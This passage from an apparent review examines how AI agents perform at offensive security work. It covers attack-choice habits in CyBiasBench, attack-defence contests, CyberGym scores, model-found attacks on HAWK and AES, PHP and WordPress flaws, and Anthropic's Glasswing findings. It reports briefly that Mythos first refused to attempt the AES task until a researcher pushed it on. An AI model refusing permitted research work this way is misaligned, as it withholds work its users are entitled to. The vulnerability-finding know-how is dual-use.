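An agent that reasons about its target should choose attacks that suit the target. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) had five agents look for flaws in three web applications. The researchers recorded the agents' requests and sorted the attacks into ten kinds, such as SQL injection and path traversal. In 180 sessions, the agents could choose their own attacks.

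| Agent | Kinds of attack tried per session | Share of attack requests for the session's most frequent kind | Success rate of attack requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8 | 32% | 32% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.7 | 45% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.2 | 35% | 26% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 51% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 67% | 32% |

Behavior varied more between agents than between prompts. A simple classifier identified the agent from its choice of attacks 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Trying more kinds of attack didn't generally lead to more success. Gemini tried only about three kinds per session, but its requests succeeded about as often as Claude's.

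In another 450 sessions, the researchers told the agent to concentrate on one kind of attack. Agents followed this instruction more fully when they already favoured that kind, but how often it had worked for them before made no significant difference. The average success rate fell for all five agents, least for GLM (less than one percentage point) and most for Gemini (almost 14).

These habits resemble pattern recall, since the agents seem to rely on a familiar set of attacks. But the main results are averages over the three applications, so they don't show whether an agent changed its approach between them. Human testers also specialize, and an agent may have a good reason to start by looking for exposed information, because what it finds can guide later attacks. The number of requests is an imperfect measure of attention, since some attacks take one request and others take hundreds.

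### When an opponent responds

Most capture-the-flag tasks don't change while the agent works on them. In attack-and-defence contests, however, each team receives a copy of the same vulnerable programs, and has to repair its own copy and keep it running while attacking the other team's. An attack that worked a minute ago may fail because the opponent has repaired the flaw.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues included ten such contests in CAIBench. Each side had one agent for attack and one for defence, and a match lasted 20 minutes. Teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their own service available, and lost points when it failed. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and entered its model alias1. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two.

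The paper describes these results as 20–40% success and contrasts them with scores of 70–89% on multiple-choice security questions. The contrast is misleading because the 20–40% is the share of machines on which a model won. If two equally good teams tie on half of the machines, each can expect to win only a quarter, however skilled they are. The records of individual matches are better evidence of weakness, because they show that the agents captured few flags and that their services often malfunctioned or went down. Defence in these matches, like secure coding, requires removing the flaw without breaking the program, but with a time limit and an active attacker.

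The company's claim that its own agent scored 2.6 times as many points as the next best also warrants caution. It compares alias1's best scores from four matches with the scores of opponents that each played only one. Those matches used only two of the easiest machines.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results after testing seven models on single flaws, flaws hidden among other systems, chains of flaws and targets with active defences. The models struggled with the complex settings, and none got past the defences. Both studies date from October 2025, before the models that nearly completed Cybench, so they can't show what current agents would do against an opponent.

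Long scenarios can test some of the same skills without a second team. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* measures, among other things, whether a model chooses well between several ways to continue an attack, keeps to its constraints, and recovers when the state of the system changes unexpectedly.

### What a puzzle leaves out

A standard contest task mainly tests whether the agent can work out what an attacker could do, which is one part of adversary reasoning. The task supplies the attacker's access and aim. The agent knows that it should look for a flag and that there is at least one way to get it. On the message board from the first section, somebody would first have to realise that users might want to read each other's letters and that the owner wouldn't allow it.

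Knowing that a flaw exists also removes the problem of false alarms. Many models in the previous section flagged repaired code almost as often as vulnerable code. In a contest, such a model could try every suspicion against the target and lose only time, because the attempts would reveal which one was right. No task in Cybench has the answer "this program is secure". Adding repaired targets would test whether an agent recognises that an attack has become impossible, although the tester would need to be sure that no other way in remained.

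Defence also requires more thoroughness than attack. A model could be excellent at finding one way in, which is enough to capture a flag, and still overlook others when it writes or repairs code.

GPT-5.5, for example, captured the flag in every Cybench run it didn't refuse, but most of its working solutions in Endor Labs' test of coding agents were vulnerable. The two tests differ in almost everything, including the programs, the kinds of flaw and the agent software. In Cybench, the model is also told to attack, while in Endor Labs' test it is asked for a feature and has to consider for itself who might abuse it.

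## Judging flaws that models find in real software

A capture-the-flag target contains at least one deliberately planted flaw, and the solution may be in the model's training data. Neither is true of a zero-day, a vulnerability in real software that its maintainers don't yet know about. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had written down, but it may have memorised the kind of flaw. After reading about thousands of missing length checks, it might find another in a program that nobody had examined closely, with no more understanding of attackers than a static analysis tool has.

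### Questions to ask about a discovery

How much a discovery reveals about the model depends on details that announcements often leave out.

| Question | Stronger evidence of skill | Weaker evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|
| What confirmed the flaw? | A test that others can run, such as an input that crashes the program | A convincing explanation |
| How many false reports came with it? | Few, out of everything the model flagged | Nobody counted them |
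| Who or what guided the search? | The model had the code and a general goal | A person or another tool had already found the suspicious spot |
| Was it a variant of a known flaw? | No related flaw on record | The same mistake, already repaired elsewhere in the program |

Flaws that models report need to be confirmed because models can describe imaginary flaws as fluently as real ones. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that models have become good at producing real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. A crash shows that the program fails, but not whether an attacker could supply the input that caused it or gain anything from the failure. Missing authorisation doesn't cause a crash, so a test for it has to show one user reading another's data.

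False reports matter more in real software than in the balanced tests of earlier sections, because most code isn't vulnerable. Suppose 20 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the safe ones. It will report 16 real flaws and 499 false ones, so 97% of its reports are wrong. An announcement that mentioned only the 16 would make the model look excellent. If the model also wrote a test for each function it flagged and dropped the reports that the tests didn't confirm, most of the 499 would disappear.

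Other tools can guide a model's search as much as people can. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs, may already have produced the crash that a model then explains. Variants of known flaws are also easier to find, because programmers often repeat a mistake or fix it in only one place.

A model might also look up a flaw instead of finding it, since a project's records can reveal a fix before most users have installed it. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber tried to prevent this when he had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audit WordPress, the popular website software. According to CyberInsider, he gave the model a clean copy of the latest version and told it to avoid changelogs and online comparisons of patches. That instruction is less reliable than cutting the network connection. The model found an SQL injection that required no login and a complex way to use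 it to run code on the server. SQL injection is a very familiar type of flaw, but the way to run code depended on how WordPress works.

### CyberGym

The benchmark *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 known flaws from 188 real software projects written mainly in C and C++. The agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The evaluators then run that input on both the unrepaired and repaired versions, and the attempt succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes.

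The best combinations of agent and model solved about 20% of the tasks in 2025. By October 2026 the best models solved more than 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's figures of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised security work.

The description states that there is a flaw and roughly what it is, which is often the hardest part for a reviewer to work out, so these scores don't mean that a model would find 85% of the flaws in a program. The agent still has to get an input to the faulty line, for example by building a file that passes a series of format checks and then misstates its own length. It can do this by following the program's logic or by trying many inputs until one works, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

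Contamination could also inflate the scores, because the flaws and their repairs are public and models may have seen them in training. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since models have become much better at finding unpublished flaws too. CyberGym led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches, which are repairs that left part of the problem in place. The incomplete patches were new findings, but easier ones, because the agent started from a description of the original flaw.

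### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented discovery of 2026 is a weakness in a cryptographic design rather than a program. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much faster attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Such a scheme lets the holder of a private key sign messages so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed them, and an attacker who works out the private key can forge signatures. HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards body.

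HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The same lattice can be described in many ways, and its structure is obvious in some descriptions but hard to see in others. Roughly speaking, HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice, and the private key undoes the disguise. Recovering the private key is a form of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find how two descriptions of the same lattice correspond.

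The attack uses an automorphism, a symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Obvious symmetries, such as moving every point to the opposite side of the centre, don't help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a less obvious symmetry would permit an attack, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could feasibly find. Mythos found one and used it to shorten the search for the private key.

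For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The published code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack, but they have only about half their intended strength, measured in bits. Doubling the key size would restore that strength but reduce the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Green thinks that HAWK, which had a real chance of becoming a standard, is now very unlikely to become one.

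The model worked with one Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography. The researcher mostly gave help like a project manager's, such as advice on tracking ideas and on which software libraries to use for checking results. People also chose the target and built an environment where several agents running the model could exchange messages, read published papers and use mathematical software.

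The agents surveyed the literature, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. Two of them investigated the idea behind the attack. One wrongly dismissed it as infeasible, while the other kept going and found a way to use it. They exchanged messages until both agreed it worked, and the model then wrote a program that carries out the whole attack. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

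Much of this is consistent with the model recalling existing work. It needed to know the standard methods of attacking lattices and the earlier theorem, which indicated what to look for. Green writes that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

But no paper had reported that HAWK had a usable symmetry. To get from the theorem to a recovered key, the model had to establish a new fact about this lattice, work out how the fact shortened the search, and turn the result into a program. A serious error at any step would have stopped the program from recovering keys. The recovered keys are therefore good evidence of a chain of inference about one system. They are less complete evidence of adversary reasoning, because cryptographers had already defined what the attacker has and wants, much as a capture-the-flag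 task does.

### What a runnable attack adds

Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. With the new method, the attacker no longer has to guess among 256 values, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

Nobody can confirm this attack by running it because, as Green explains, it would still take 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker would first need 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the secret key. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by generating a key and seeing whether the code recovers it.

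The AES work also shows how people can guide a search without giving technical advice. Mythos at first refused to try, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence, which looks like recall of a common opinion. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and chose the seven-round version of the cipher. Over the next days, the researcher sent three short messages that kept the model from stopping at easier results or switching to another cipher. The messages contained no cryptography, but the model would apparently have stopped without them.

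Anthropic published the reasoning the model wrote when it found the central idea. The model reviewed earlier agents' attempts, proposed and rejected several transformations, and then tested a promising one by calculation and experiment. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced an answer, but this record would be hard to explain if the model had retrieved a known solution.

The researchers then tried other designs. They found a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, but only modest improvements against three others, including the hash function SHA-1. They don't say how many attempts failed, so the HAWK result shows what the model can do with a large budget but not how often it succeeds.

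### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers fixed two vulnerabilities that let attackers without an account run their own code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both arise when PHP has to abandon a request at a bad moment, for instance because it has reached its memory limit. In one, PHP leaves internal data half-built and later treats it as complete. In the other, it keeps a reference to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

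The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the half-built data problem, and traces the problem's history in *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026). In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser discovered a vulnerability related to PHP's memory limit. In 2020 somebody reported that long inputs could exhaust the memory and stop PHP from cleaning up temporary files, which seemed harmless. In 2024, according to the PHP Foundation, a developer fixing a problem from an outside audit noticed the first signs of the present flaw. The PHP team suspected that someone might be able to exploit it, but didn't know how and couldn't agree on a fix.

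Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a way to run code on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. Constantin (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

Calif's researchers hadn't expected to find anything critical, because others had already examined PHP extensively with AI. They attribute their success to asking the right questions about Esser's earlier findings, and say that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. So a person who remembered an old case supplied the general idea that an interruption at the memory limit can leave something dangerous behind.

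To show that an outsider could exploit the flaw, someone had to work out which PHP operation to interrupt, what it would leave unfinished, and what later code would do with the result. Developers knew about the suspicious behaviour in 2024 but hadn't worked all of this out. Calif's researchers and the model did so together, so this case is better evidence of what an expert can do with a model than of what the model can do alone. The reports from OpenAI and Wiz suggest that the discovery didn't depend on Calif's particular questions.

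### Anthropic's ledger of findings

A record of everything a model flagged shows its mistakes as well as the successes that become famous. Anthropic keeps a partial record of this kind for Project Glasswing, in which selected companies and open-source projects have used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities since April 2026. The public part covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without anything appearing in the public record.

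EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and a critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), give these figures for 2 November:

| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model flagged | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that they confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
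| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates that reviewers had checked. Those were only a sixth of all the candidates. If reviewers had picked them at random, about 35,800 of all the candidates would be real. If they had started with the most convincing ones, a much smaller share of the rest could be real. The counts alone establish only that at least 16% of all the candidates are real.

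VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, puts duplicates at 4.4% of all findings. But the duplicate label seems to apply only to entries in the public ledger, and duplicates make up about 23% of those. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, so it doesn't necessarily lower the true-positive rate, but it isn't a new discovery.

VulnCheck's main complaint is that the findings have had little effect. Since the start of September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes. The company counted 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, that credit Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. These numbers are a poor measure of the model's skill, since fixes could be few because the flaws hardly matter, because volunteers can't keep up, or because the ledger doesn't yet show all the repairs. Cornelißen compared the review with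 Anthropic's own figures and found part of the criticism justified, but attributed another part to a misreading of those figures.

The number of confirmed flaws can't show whether the model recalls or reasons. A model could find many real flaws by knowing the common mistakes and testing each suspicion, because hardly anyone has read most open-source code with all of those mistakes in mind. It would help to take a random sample of the confirmed flaws and record how much each one depends on rules specific to its program.

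### What maintainers receive

Software maintainers sometimes judge reports more harshly than outside reviewers do. Anthropic now offers OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking reports to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports on curl didn't describe vulnerabilities.

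That leaves 44%, far below 94.2%, although one project is a small sample and a rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug. The difference may arise because an outside reviewer can confirm that a function fails on some input, while the developers also know whether an attacker could control that input. If so, the model flagged a dangerous construction in the rejected reports without identifying who could exploit it.

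Since 1 July 2026, the PHP security team has published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Anyone can send a report, using any model or none, so the ratio doesn't measure the accuracy of the best models. Anthropic writes that open-source maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. PHP's experience suggests that a project can receive both at once. The PHP team uses AI to reproduce reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

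Some projects receive few false reports because people have already filtered them out. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, paired its engineers with maintainers and with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed changes and 51 reports to 19 projects. The quality of those submissions reflects the engineers' judgement as well as the model's. Such filtering is slow. By October, Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidate flaws from its scans and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand.

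### Why finding flaws differs from avoiding them

GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped find the PHP and WordPress flaws, wrote secure code in only 42% of its attempts when working beside insecure examples in the copying experiment built on CyberGym. These results are compatible because an attacker needs to find only one of the many mistakes a programmer has to avoid.

Suppose that a program needs safeguards in 20 places, and that a model thinks of the right one in each place with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. When the model writes the program, the chance that it includes all 20 is:

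```
0.8^20  =  0.012
```

Now suppose that somebody else wrote the program and left out five of the safeguards. The chance that the same model notices at least one omission is:

```
1 − 0.2^5  =  0.9997
```

With the same knowledge, a model writes a secure program about 1% of the time but finds a flaw almost every time it searches for one. Real mistakes aren't independent, so the true difference may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

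A model searching for flaws also gets better feedback than one writing code. When it suspects a flaw, it can build an input, run the program and abandon the idea if nothing happens. A model that forgets a safeguard while writing code doesn't get this feedback. The agents that attacked HAWK also had 60 hours to work on a single question. A coding agent could attack its own work before submitting it, but it would have to decide to do so, or a developer would have to ask and pay for the extra time.

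Fixing a flaw can take much more work than finding it. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, reports that the fix for the half-built data changed 390 files. PHP's old design worked only if every function that asked for memory left its data in a safe state whenever the request failed, and nobody could keep to that rule everywhere. Because an attacker needed only one place where the rule broke, the developers had to change the design so that safety no longer depended on it.

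*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of some of these skills. The benchmark is built from 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 projects, and agents have to discover a flaw, produce an input that triggers it and write a repair. A model that found many of these flaws but repaired few would show how much the two abilities can differ. But writing a repair is easier in one respect than writing secure code from the start, because the agent already knows that something is wrong.
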